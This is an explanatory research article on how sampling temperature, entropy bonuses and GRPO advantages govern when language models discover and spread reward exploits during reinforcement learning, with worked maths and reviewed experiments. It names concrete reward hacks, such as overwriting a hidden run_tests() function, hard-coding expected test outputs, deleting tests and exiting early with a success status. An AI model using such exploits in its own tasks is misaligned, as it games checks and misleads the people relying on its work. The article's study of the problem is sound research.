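# Sampling temperature and entropy bonuses as the mutation rate in the discovery of reward exploits

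## How training on sampled answers finds and spreads an exploit

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. But the check rarely matches the task exactly. An exploit is a behaviour that earns high reward without doing the intended task, and learning one is called reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that training reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution. Its list of known exploits in programming tasks includes deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs and exiting early with a success status.

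Training on sampled answers can reward an exploit only after the model has written it, much as natural selection acts only on variants that mutation has already produced. The sampling temperature and the entropy bonus affect how often the model writes improbable answers, so the comparison with evolution treats them as a mutation rate.

### One training step

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over what it writes next. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the vocabulary, the network computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The sampling software draws one token at random using these probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats until the answer, called a rollout, is complete. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026)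 points out that appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a programming environment with one deliberate hole. They took 992 medium and hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each prompt tells the model that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function. A model can solve the problem, or it can write a run_tests() of its own that accepts wrong code, which amounts to overwriting the tests. The reward is

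$$r = 0.5\,[\text{code compiles}] + 3\,[\text{code passes the hidden tests or the model's own run\_tests()}]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Either route earns 3.5. Deng and colleagues label the rollouts that overwrite the tests, but the labels serve only for measurement and do not enter the reward.

A step in their default set-up starts with 16 prompts. The policy produces 16 rollouts for each, 256 in all, and the reward program scores every one. The training algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO compares each rollout only with the others written for the same prompt. Rollout *i* receives the advantage

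$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. The update then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to its size. GRPO usually also limits how far one update can move the policy.

Applying the formula to some possible groups of 16 gives the following advantages. "Failed" means here that the code compiles but passes neither check.

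| Solved | Overwrote the tests | Failed | Advantage of a solution | Advantage of overwriting | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 15 | – | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 13 | +2.08 | – | −0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | – | – | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

With three solutions and one overwriting in the group, the update treats all four alike. If no rollout solves the problem, the single overwriting receives all of the positive signal, and its advantage more than doubles. Part of that increase comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all rewards agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of GRPO towards questions that almost every answer gets right or almost every answer gets wrong. A hard problem on which only a rare exploit earns reward is one of these questions.

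When all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens when all 16 fail, but also when ten solve the problem and six pass by overwriting the tests, in which case the reward neither favours nor discourages the exploit. Developers take this property into account when they build training sets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Reflection Team built a set of questions to teach its Beam language model to admit ignorance. The team scored 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded the questions whose responses all received the same reward. The starting model rarely admitted ignorance, so the team first trained it on written examples of doing so, reasoning that a behaviour must be present before reinforcement learning can strengthen it.

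### What happens to an exploit that no rollout used

In the group with three solutions, 13 failures and no overwriting, the reward for overwriting plays no part in the update. A small model makes this exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, write out the GRPO update for a policy that chooses among a short list of actions and has one logit ℓ for each. After a group of *G* rollouts, the logit of action *c* changes by

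$$\Delta \ell(c) = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{a_i = c\} - \pi(c)\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, π(*c*) is the current probability of *c*, and the indicator equals 1 when rollout *i* took action *c*. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the terms containing π(*c*) cancel. The logit of *c* therefore changes by η/*G* times the total advantage of the rollouts that took *c*. If no rollout took *c*, its logit does not change.

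The probability of an unsampled exploit can still drift, because probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose the coding policy has just three actions: solving, failing and overwriting. The update raises the logit for solving and lowers the logit for failing by the same amount. For a small step, the probability of overwriting then falls if solving is more common than failing, and rises a little if failing is more common. So on problems that the model mostly solves, an exploit it never samples slowly becomes rarer.

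An experiment with a harmless rare action shows the same decline. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a text game in which a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer becomes the better choice after two failures with the key. When the training games showed the switch to the hammer in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it at the standard budget. Training kept rewarding the key, and the hammer lost between a quarter and a half of its already small probability. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups containing at least one winning use of the hammer; about 35 such groups gave even odds of learning the switch. That figure is specific to this game and training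 recipe. The hammer is also a legitimate move rather than an exploit, but the update depends only on the reward, so that distinction does not affect it.

Training can change a model's behavior on a problem even without a direct signal there. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so behavior rewarded on one problem can appear on another. In one of the runs by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet the probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because the model had learned a general rule from the other obstacles. Deng and colleagues include a similar effect in their model of reward hacking, in which overwriting on one coding problem can raise the rate of overwriting on others. An exploit therefore has to appear somewhere in training, but not on every problem it spreads to.

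### Temperature, policy entropy and the entropy bonus

Temperature acts at the moment of sampling. It is the number *T* by which the sampling software divides every logit before applying softmax:

$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

where *z_v* is the logit of token *v* and the sum runs over the vocabulary. At *T* = 1 the software samples from the policy's own probabilities. A higher *T* flattens the distribution and makes improbable tokens more likely; as *T* approaches zero, the most probable token wins every time. Changing the temperature leaves the weights as they are. Its main effect on training comes through the rollouts that end up in the batch.

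Deng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The Reflection Team trained Beam at 1.0, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the same temperature for their small models. Many developers also cut off the tail of the distribution with nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. That total was 0.99 for Beam and 0.95 in the coding environment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that the cut-off is used because a long rollout offers many opportunities to draw a low-probability token, and one such token can derail the reasoning or invalidate a tool call. The cut-off also restricts discovery, because an exploit that requires a token outside the retained set cannot appear in the batch.

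Policy entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. For a single position it is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_v \pi(v)\ln \pi(v)$$

and the policy entropy is the average of this quantity over the positions in the model's answers. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A policy that is certain of its next token has an entropy of zero, a fair choice between two tokens gives 0.69 nats, and a uniform choice among 128,000 tokens gives 11.8. Trained models sit near the bottom of that range. During Beam's training, the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which estimates the entropy, rose from 0.37 to 0.50 nats.

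An entropy bonus puts this quantity into the training objective, so that the update maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \tau\,H(\pi)$$

with the coefficient τ fixing how much a nat of uncertainty is worth in units of reward. Where temperature changes what the software draws from a given policy, the bonus changes the policy itself. It can also raise the probability of a token that no rollout has sampled, because the entropy formula covers the whole vocabulary. Developers add it to prevent entropy collapse, the fall of policy entropy towards zero during training, after which the model hardly varies its answers. Yang and colleagues describe the difficulty of setting it: too small a coefficient fails to prevent the collapse, and too large a one makes the model's writing excessively random. They also report strong results both with and without the bonus, so its value seems to depend heavily on the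 setting.

### Mutation, selection and the comparison

In biology, a mutation is a change in an organism's hereditary material, often an error in copying it. The mutation rate is the probability of such a change per generation, either at one position in the sequence or across the whole sequence. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and most of those that have a noticeable effect are harmful. Without mutation, a population has no new variants for selection to act on, but above a certain rate, called the error threshold, selection can no longer maintain the fittest sequence.

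Under selection, variants that reproduce better than average increase their share of the population at the expense of the rest. Fitness measures that reproductive success. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a lineage's share of the next generation is its number of offspring divided by the total population. A variant that starts at 1 percent and leaves twice as many offspring as its competitors makes up just under 2 percent of the population after one generation and about 91 percent after ten. Selection cannot increase the share of a variant that is absent from the population, however fit it would have been.

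| Evolution | Training on sampled answers | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Behaviour | Solving the problem, or overwriting the tests |
| Fitness | Reward, compared with the rest of the group | 3.5 by either route, 0.5 for code that compiles and fails |
| Mutation | Sampling something improbable | A rollout that starts to define its own run_tests() |
| Mutation rate | Temperature and entropy bonus | *T* = 0.7 in the default set-up |
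| Population | Batch of rollouts | 256 rollouts per step |
| Selection | Update weighted by advantage | Higher probability for whatever earned 3.5 |

The entries on selection rest on mathematics as well as resemblance. Let *s* equal 1 for an answer that overwrites the tests and 0 for any other, and let *w* be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that answer. Soubki and colleagues show that the change in the share of overwriting answers is then

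$$\Delta \bar{s} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s)$$

which is the Price equation of evolutionary biology in the case where an answer keeps its trait from one step to the next. They checked it on a small language model that learned to follow users' wrong hints in arithmetic, and their estimates came within 0.033 of the change they measured. The equation is an identity, though. It accounts for a change that has already happened and would hold for any update at all, so a good fit shows that the bookkeeping works and leaves open whether anyone can forecast an exploit's growth.

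Under GRPO, how quickly a behaviour spreads depends on how common it is and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The Reflection Team measured both before training began and used them to predict rewards. Across 318 runs, these predictions correlated with the realised gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based only on the best the starting model could do in several attempts. The team's method also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes a way to change an exploit's fitness directly. A second model inspected programming answers that had passed their tests, and any answer it flagged as reward hacking lost its score for correctness. The team had to revise the inspection rules during the run as Beam found new hacks.

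The analogy is looser for mutation. Offspring inherit a mutation whether or not it helps, but an improbable rollout does not change the weights unless rewards differ within its group. The starting policy also gives overwriting some probability, so sampling produces a behaviour that was already possible, whereas a mutation can create a sequence that no member of the population carried. The entropy bonus is closer to biological mutation because it shifts probability towards rare tokens regardless of reward.

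If the comparison holds even roughly, it raises two questions. The first is whether more random sampling finds exploits sooner. The natural measure is onset, which Deng and colleagues define as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts use the exploit. They could not predict onset from the initial rate of hacking alone. The second question is whether the same randomness weakens the selection that spreads an exploit, by spoiling rollouts that would otherwise have carried it out correctly and earned the reward.

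## How temperature changes the chance of sampling an exploit

More random sampling does make a rare exploit turn up sooner, up to a point, and the definition of temperature determines by how much. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Dividing the logit by *T* before taking the exponential is therefore the same as raising the probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescaling so that the total is one:

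$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{\pi(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u \pi(u)^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature *T* raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, π(*a*)/π(*b*), to the power 1/*T*. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 shrinks to 100 to 1 at *T* = 1.5 and grows to about 19,000 to 1 at *T* = 0.7. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy writing a coding answer gives probability 0.95 to the token that continues an ordinary solution and 0.001 to each of fifty others, one of which begins an exploit. At *T* = 1.5, raising each probability to the power 1/*T* turns 0.001 into 0.01 and 0.95 into 0.966. These values sum to 0.966 + 50 × 0.01 = 1.466 over all 51 tokens, so the exploit's token now has a probability of 0.01/1.466, or about 0.007.

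The table assumes that every rollout reaches one such point and that a training step has 4,096 rollouts. That size is realistic because the language model described in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) trained on 256 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each.

| Temperature | Ordinary token | Exploit token | Expected attempts per 4,096 rollouts | Chance of at least one in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.997 | 0.00006 | 0.2 | 0.09% |
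| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 4 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.007 | 28 | 10% |

The number of exploit attempts grows by a factor of about 120 from the lowest temperature to the highest. The frequency of each of the other 49 rare tokens grows by the same factor, so the exploit still accounts for only one in fifty departures from the ordinary continuation.

Differentiating the power law at *T* = 1 shows that a small rise in temperature increases a token's probability only if that probability is below e^(−*H*), where *H* is the entropy at that position. Here *H* is 0.39 nats, so the threshold is 0.67. Once training has made the exploit's token the most likely one, raising the temperature makes it less likely to be sampled.

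Discovery depends on the total probability of the exploit rather than the probability of any one token. A model can begin to overwrite a test function in many ways, such as with a comment, an import or the definition itself, and the probabilities of these routes add up. Below, *p* is the chance that a rollout carries out the exploit by any route.

### Exploits that need several improbable choices

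If an exploit needs two improbable choices, its probability is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Temperature changes both probabilities, so its effect compounds. The next table gives the average number of rollouts before the first success when each choice is like the one in the worked example.

| Improbable choices needed | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1.0 | *T* = 1.5 |
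|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 2 | 320 million | 1 million | 22,000 |
| 3 | 5.8 trillion | 1 billion | 3.2 million |

At 4,096 rollouts per step, the two-choice exploit takes about 79,000 steps to sample at *T* = 0.7, about 240 at *T* = 1 and five at *T* = 1.5. Any ordinary training run is far shorter than 79,000 steps. Temperature thus matters most for elaborate exploits, since simple ones are sampled quickly even without raising it.

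The benefit of a higher temperature depends on how many improbable choices an exploit requires, and a long exploit may require only one. After a model has written that it will replace the test function, the tokens that carry out the replacement may each be very likely. Raising the temperature makes the rare choice more probable but these likely tokens less probable. If an exploit needs the single rare choice and also the 0.95 token at ten other positions, its overall probability is highest near *T* = 1.1 and is lower at *T* = 1.5 than at *T* = 1. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) builds a training method on the same observation, that every rollout has a temperature at which the policy is most likely to produce it. The section on the error threshold covers the damage that noise does to long answers, including exploits.

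### How long the first attempt takes

A group of *G* rollouts misses the exploit entirely with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*, so the chance of at least one attempt is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

For small *p* this is close to *Gp*. *Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression for the chance that at least one of several answers to a problem is correct. With 64 answers, a success rate of 7 percent per answer gives a 99 percent chance of at least one correct answer.

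GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so the number of groups containing an exploit is a better measure of exposure than the number of attempts. Suppose, as a guess, that the coding exploit needs about 35 such groups, as the hammer did in the text game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. A fixed policy with 256 groups per step would then produce that many in about 150 steps at *T* = 0.7, nine at *T* = 1 and two at *T* = 1.5.

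The average wait for the first attempt is 1/*p* rollouts, or 1/(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) steps of *n* rollouts each. With the 256 rollouts per step that Deng and colleagues used in their coding environment, the one-choice exploit takes an average of 71 steps to appear at *T* = 0.7, a little over four at *T* = 1 and just over one at *T* = 1.5. When the average wait is long, it also varies widely between runs. With an average of 71 steps, the exploit appears within the first four steps in about one run in twenty, and has still not appeared after 210 steps in another one in twenty. The onset of hacking can therefore differ by chance between two runs with identical settings, especially at low temperature, which may partly explain why Deng and colleagues could not predict onset from the initial rate of hacking.

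These waits hold only if *p* stays fixed until the first attempt. On problems that the model mostly solves, the probability of an unsampled exploit tends to fall, so the model may never try it. The two-choice exploit at *T* = 1, for example, starts with 0.004 expected attempts per step. If its probability fell by 1 percent at every step, the expected number of attempts over an endless run would be 0.004/0.01, or about 0.4, and about two-thirds of runs would never sample it. A higher temperature early in training would then affect whether the model ever finds the exploit, as well as how soon.

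### The tail of the vocabulary

The worked example has 51 tokens, while a modern vocabulary has 100,000 or more, nearly all of which make no sense at any given position. Softmax still gives each a probability above zero, and the power law raises the smallest probabilities by the largest factors. Suppose the ordinary token still has probability 0.95, the fifty alternatives have 0.00099 each, and another 100,000 tokens share the remaining 0.0005.

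| Temperature | Ordinary token | Fifty alternatives together | 100,000 tail tokens together | Exploit token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0010 |
| 1.2 | 85% | 14% | 1% | 0.0028 |
| 1.5 | 55% | 28% | 17% | 0.0057 |
| 2.0 | 10% | 16% | 74% | 0.0033 |

The tail absorbs more and more of the probability, until it takes some from the exploit as well. In this example the exploit's token is most likely near *T* = 1.6. The useful range probably ends earlier in practice, because one tail token can spoil the rest of an answer. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics at many fixed temperatures, and it converged satisfactorily only below about 1.4. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a program that checks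 the answer.)

Truncation removes the least probable tokens before sampling. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, while top-k keeps a fixed number *k* of the most probable tokens. Both then rescale the kept probabilities to sum to one.

In the 51-token example, top-p sampling with a total of 0.95 keeps only the ordinary token at both *T* = 1 and *T* = 0.7, so the exploit becomes impossible. Deng and colleagues sampled at *T* = 0.7 with the same top-p setting, and their models still learned to overwrite the tests. Top-p must have kept every token in the overwrites they sampled, so that exploit cannot have depended on a choice as improbable as the one in the example.

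Raising the temperature before top-p truncation can make an excluded exploit available again. At *T* = 1.5 the ordinary token has a probability of only 0.66, so top-p has to keep 43 of the fifty alternatives to reach 0.95. With the large vocabulary, it has to keep all fifty and about 70,000 tail tokens, so it hardly filters anything. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens at every temperature, and temperature doesn't change their ranking, so an exploit that top-k excludes at *T* = 1 is still excluded at *T* = 1.5.

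### Where temperature enters the training code

Training code computes the policy's probabilities twice, once in the sampler to draw tokens and once in the learner to compute the gradient for updating the weights. A developer can divide the logits by *T* in both places or only in the sampler, and the choice determines whether temperature has any lasting effect.

It is common to divide the logits by the temperature in both the sampler and the learner. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, read the code of 19 training programs and found that 13 do this, five do not, and one was unclear. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) traces the practice to OpenAI's code from 2019. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, also divide in both places, even though their temperature changes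 from token to token. They store each token's temperature and divide by it again in the learner.

When the division happens in both places, the model can cancel it. Write *z′* = *z*/*T* for the divided logits. If the training objective is reward alone, everything in it depends on *z′*. The network can produce any *z′* that it could have produced at *T* = 1 by making its raw logits *T* times as large, for instance by scaling up the weights of its last layer. Training at temperature *T* therefore amounts to training at *T* = 1 from a flatter starting policy, with a different step size. For plain gradient steps with learning rate η,

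$$\Delta z' = \frac{\eta}{T^2}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial z'}$$

The steps scale as 1/*T*², with one factor of 1/*T* from the gradient and the other from dividing the updated logit by *T*. At *T* = 1.5 they are 2.25 times smaller than at *T* = 1. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients by their recent size, roughly remove the factor from the gradient.

Under this arrangement, temperature supplies extra variation at the start, and selection then removes it. Wang and colleagues in effect tested this by dividing every logit of a 2-billion-parameter model by 1.2, which raised its policy entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 nats, and then training it on mathematics problems with untruncated sampling at *T* = 1. After 50 steps the entropy was back at about 0.30 in both runs. Biological mutation, by contrast, introduces new variants in every generation. Still, the flatter start may be enough for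 an exploit to become established, because a few early successes can make it probable enough for selection to keep reinforcing it.

The cancellation is incomplete when the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. If the code also divides the starting model's logits by *T*, the penalty pulls the policy towards a flattened version of that model throughout training, so the temperature still has some effect.

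### When only the sampler uses the temperature

If the learner does not divide the logits by the sampling temperature, the update treats rollouts from one distribution as if they came from another. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that the data are then off-policy at every rollout temperature other than 1. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that leaving out the division made the policy move away from its starting point faster than expected, and performance deteriorated.

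Wang and colleagues derived how this mismatch affects entropy. Advantages within a group sum to zero, but many training programs weight every token equally, so long answers count for more. Wrong answers tend to be longer, which makes the net advantage negative. When the sampler and learner use the same temperature, the net advantage has no first-order effect on entropy on average. When the sampler is hotter than the learner, a negative net advantage sharpens the policy and a positive one flattens it. These effects reverse when the sampler is cooler.

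Their experiments confirmed the predicted directions of entropy change. With the sampler at *T* = 1.2 and the learner at *T* = 1, entropy fell by about 0.012 nats per step when training counted over-length answers as failures, and rose by about 0.021 when it left those answers out of the update. Raising only the sampler's temperature may therefore make the policy less varied, depending on how the code handles over-length answers.

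The standard remedy is an importance weight, which multiplies each token's contribution by π(*v*)/π_*T*(*v*). In the worked example at *T* = 1.5, the exploit's token gets a weight of 0.15, so the 28 attempts per step count for as much as 4.1 unweighted ones, the number expected at *T* = 1. For a given advantage, the correction keeps the average push towards the exploit the same as at *T* = 1 but spreads it over more attempts, so the exploit still appears sooner but gains less from each appearance. The weight does not correct the advantages, which depend on which answers the sampler happened to put in the group, as *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (Pan, 2026) notes.

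Large weights make the gradient noisy, and *Let It Calm* proves that the resulting variance grows as *T* moves away from 1 in either direction. Developers therefore often cap the weights. Pan sampled at 0.8 and capped them at 2. A token with the exploit's probability would need a weight of 5.3 at that temperature, so under the cap its average push is only 38 percent of its value at *T* = 1. Cooling with capped weights should therefore slow the spread of a rare exploit as well as its discovery, although Pan measured accuracy in mathematics and did not look for reward hacking. Correct weights also require the code to record the right probability. By default, the sampling program vLLM reports the probability from before the division by *T*, which makes the weight wrong without any warning.

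Importance weights do not fix the problem truncation causes. Every kept token needs the same weight, the total probability of the kept set, so weighting shrinks the unwanted push slightly without changing its direction. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 98 percent of the effect on entropy remained after weighting. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. The learner can apply the sampler's cut-off too, by setting the logits of all excluded tokens to minus infinity, or the developer can switch truncation off.

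When truncation is uncorrected and the net advantage is negative, the average update lowers the logits of the kept tokens and raises those of the excluded ones, regardless of the reward they would earn. Tokens that no rollout can contain become more probable, and some may eventually enter the kept set, where they can be sampled. This comes closer to undirected mutation than anything else described in this section, but it is hard to control. In runs by Wang and colleagues that counted over-length answers as failures, entropy passed 0.5 nats at step 17 and accuracy fell to zero by step 50.

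### Plausible exploits come first

Biological mutations occur largely regardless of whether they suit the organism, but sampling favors outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. Raising the temperature weakens that preference without removing it. If one exploit has probability 0.05 at *T* = 1 and another has probability 0.000001 at the same position, the first is 50,000 times as likely to be sampled at *T* = 1 and still about 1,400 times as likely at *T* = 1.5. If both earn the same reward, training will almost certainly find the first long before the second.

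Exploits often use patterns that also occur in ordinary code, such as special cases for particular inputs, early exits and hand-written test functions, so a model is likely to assign them some probability before reinforcement learning begins. In the environment of Deng and colleagues, the prompt names the function run_tests(), and coding answers naturally define functions that the prompt mentions. For an exploit of this kind, *p* may be high enough that temperature hardly affects how early it is discovered.

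Raising the temperature increases the probability of an obscure exploit by a larger factor than that of a more likely one, but most of the added variation is unrelated to exploits. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang and colleagues observe that temperature varies individual tokens, and that a model can produce many different-looking answers that all follow the same high-level strategy. Most of the fifty alternatives in the worked example might be synonyms or differently named variables. The higher temperature would make the model sample these seven times as often too, but the rollouts would still solve the problem, or fail at it, in much the same way.

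## Experiments on how soon a rare exploit takes over

If a model has to sample an exploit before the exploit can spread, rarer exploits should take over later, and more attempts at an exploit should make it take over sooner. Experiments loosely support both predictions. They mostly leave the temperature alone and change the number of attempts in other ways, such as planting a rarer exploit, sampling more rollouts per prompt or teaching the model about the exploit beforehand.

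### Keywords planted in the reward

The simplest test appears in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and the reward favoured a word that was not in the prompt, with a different word for each run.

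| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Count out of 640 | Steps until half the stories used it | Steps in a small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 88 |
| copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 | 62 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 | 51 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 | 27 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from the GRPO update of Soubki and colleagues, applied to a policy that either writes the word, with probability *p*, or doesn't. In a large group the log-odds of writing it rise by 2η√(*p*(1 − *p*)) per step, where η is the learning rate. Adding up the steps from a starting probability *p*₀ to one half gives

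$$t_{50} \approx \frac{1-2p_0}{\eta\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

For a rare word this is close to 1/(η√*p*₀), so a word 100 times rarer takes about ten times as long. The column uses the η that makes the prediction for "forgotten" match the observed 11 steps. The other predictions are roughly the right size, but the one for the rarest word is too early and those for the three above it are too late.

Prime Intellect interprets the results differently, reporting that each doubling of the frequency cuts three to five steps above about 1 percent and that the relationship flattens below that level. The table hardly supports the flattening. "Copper" and "ocean" differ by only one step, but "Tuesday" had half the frequency of "copper" and took more than twice as long.

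Chance could explain much of this irregularity. All six frequencies match whole counts out of 640, or five batches of 128, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. One occurrence in 640 is consistent with a true frequency from about 0.004 to 0.9 percent. In the small model, the low end of that range gives 550 steps and the high end gives 37. The ranges for "copper" and "ocean" overlap this frequency range almost entirely. Prime Intellect gives one result per word and mentions no repeat runs, so the order of the three rarest words could be due to chance.

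The words also differ in how well they suit the story. "Copper" fits easily into a forest tale, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, including a 20-point rise for "iron", as the model moved from fairy tales towards more specific adventure stories. Soubki and colleagues produced the same kind of side effect in a policy with a short list of actions, where traits that merely correlated with the rewarded quality became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

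### Is there a rarity floor?

Prime Intellect concludes from these runs that there is "no rarity floor" for hacks, and that low frequency affects only how fast they spread. The small model gives the same result, but only because it lets *p* grow smoothly from any value above zero. Real training draws a finite number of samples. A run of 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step draws 12,800, so a behaviour with a starting probability of one in a million would appear in only about one such run in 80. The experiment tested nothing that rare. "Tuesday" should have first appeared after about five steps, so for most of its run the word was becoming more common after it had already been found.

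A hack could also spread unusually easily on the forest prompt, because nothing else in the task competed with the keyword. In the text game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the key kept earning reward, and the rare switch to the hammer became less likely. In practice, then, a rare behaviour needs some minimum probability to spread, which depends on the number of rollouts and on the competition.

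Prime Intellect's second set of runs measured that competition. The prompts asked for a short text that followed a list of rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. A program scored how well the text followed them, and the total reward was a weighted average of this visible score and a hidden point for using the word "silver".

| How the program scored the rules | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts used "silver" |
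|---|---|---|
| Full marks only for following every rule | stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest rule only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Full marks for following any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the visible score could not improve, either because the task was too hard or because the model had already mastered it. In both cases nearly every rollout gets the same visible score, so only the keyword "silver" can put a rollout above average. When visible scores vary, a careful text without "silver" can beat a careless one with it, so training can reinforce something other than the hack. Prime Intellect tried to block the hack by banning words that contain the letter v, including "silver", but this helped the hack spread because it made the visible score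 so hard to raise that the model learned to earn the hidden point instead.

Changing the prompt had effects of a similar size. Without a system message, the 1-billion-parameter model reached the halfway point at step 64. With an instruction not to write about metals, it did so at step 41, perhaps because naming metals made related words more likely. The same instruction moved a 3-billion-parameter model's halfway point from step 66 to step 53. When told that it could optimise for any scoring pattern, the smaller model reached the halfway point at step 51, while the larger one did not hack within 100 steps. These again look like single runs. The run without a system message appears to have the same setup as the "average over all rules" run in the table, which took 58 steps instead of 64, so gaps of about six steps may be ordinary variation.

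### Why the starting rate predicts onset poorly

Deng and colleagues ran much larger coding experiments and found a weaker link between starting frequency and onset. The experiments comprise 325 runs under 33 training recipes, with more than 19 million rollouts from Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the loophole was that the model could overwrite run_tests(). In 20 others, which they call "lazy", the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for minimal code. The reward check ran only those examples, so a model could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs. Code counted as a hack only if it passed all the examples and failed all the additional hidden tests.

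Some policies that hardly hacked before training found the exploit and amplified it quickly, while some that hacked more often took much longer to reach onset. Poor measurement of the starting rate probably doesn't explain this, because Deng and colleagues sampled each of the 992 overwriting problems 1,024 times before training, about a million rollouts in total.

This qualifies Prime Intellect's result but doesn't contradict it. Prime Intellect kept the model and the task fixed and changed only the word, so any effect of starting frequency was likely to be visible. Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes, and the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of the problems can each outweigh a difference in starting frequency.

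Chance also affects when hacking takes over. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times with the larger model and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, with an average error of 24 percent. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* suggests how such differences arise. In its simulations, honest work succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and a hack always succeeds. Runs that start from identical probabilities diverge depending on which action the first few batches happen to contain, because each success makes the same action more likely in the next batch. These early draws have a large effect on when hacking takes over, but with enough training it still does, because the hack earns more.

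A single starting rate can also combine behaviours that grow at different speeds. In the lazy environment, most early answers that passed only the examples were ordinary incorrect attempts, and deliberate hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate. A likely reason is that it works on almost any problem, while each flawed algorithm fits the examples of only one.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that a model can become more ready to hack before it hacks more often. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose test program had three loopholes, including an early exit and an object that compares as equal to anything. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what weakness it might exploit. Two other language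 models graded the replies. The grades rose in the order of the questions, before sustained hacking began, and predicted later hacking better than the current hack rate did. Checkpoints with few hacks but high grades were followed by checkpoints with many hacks. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's activations reduced hacking.

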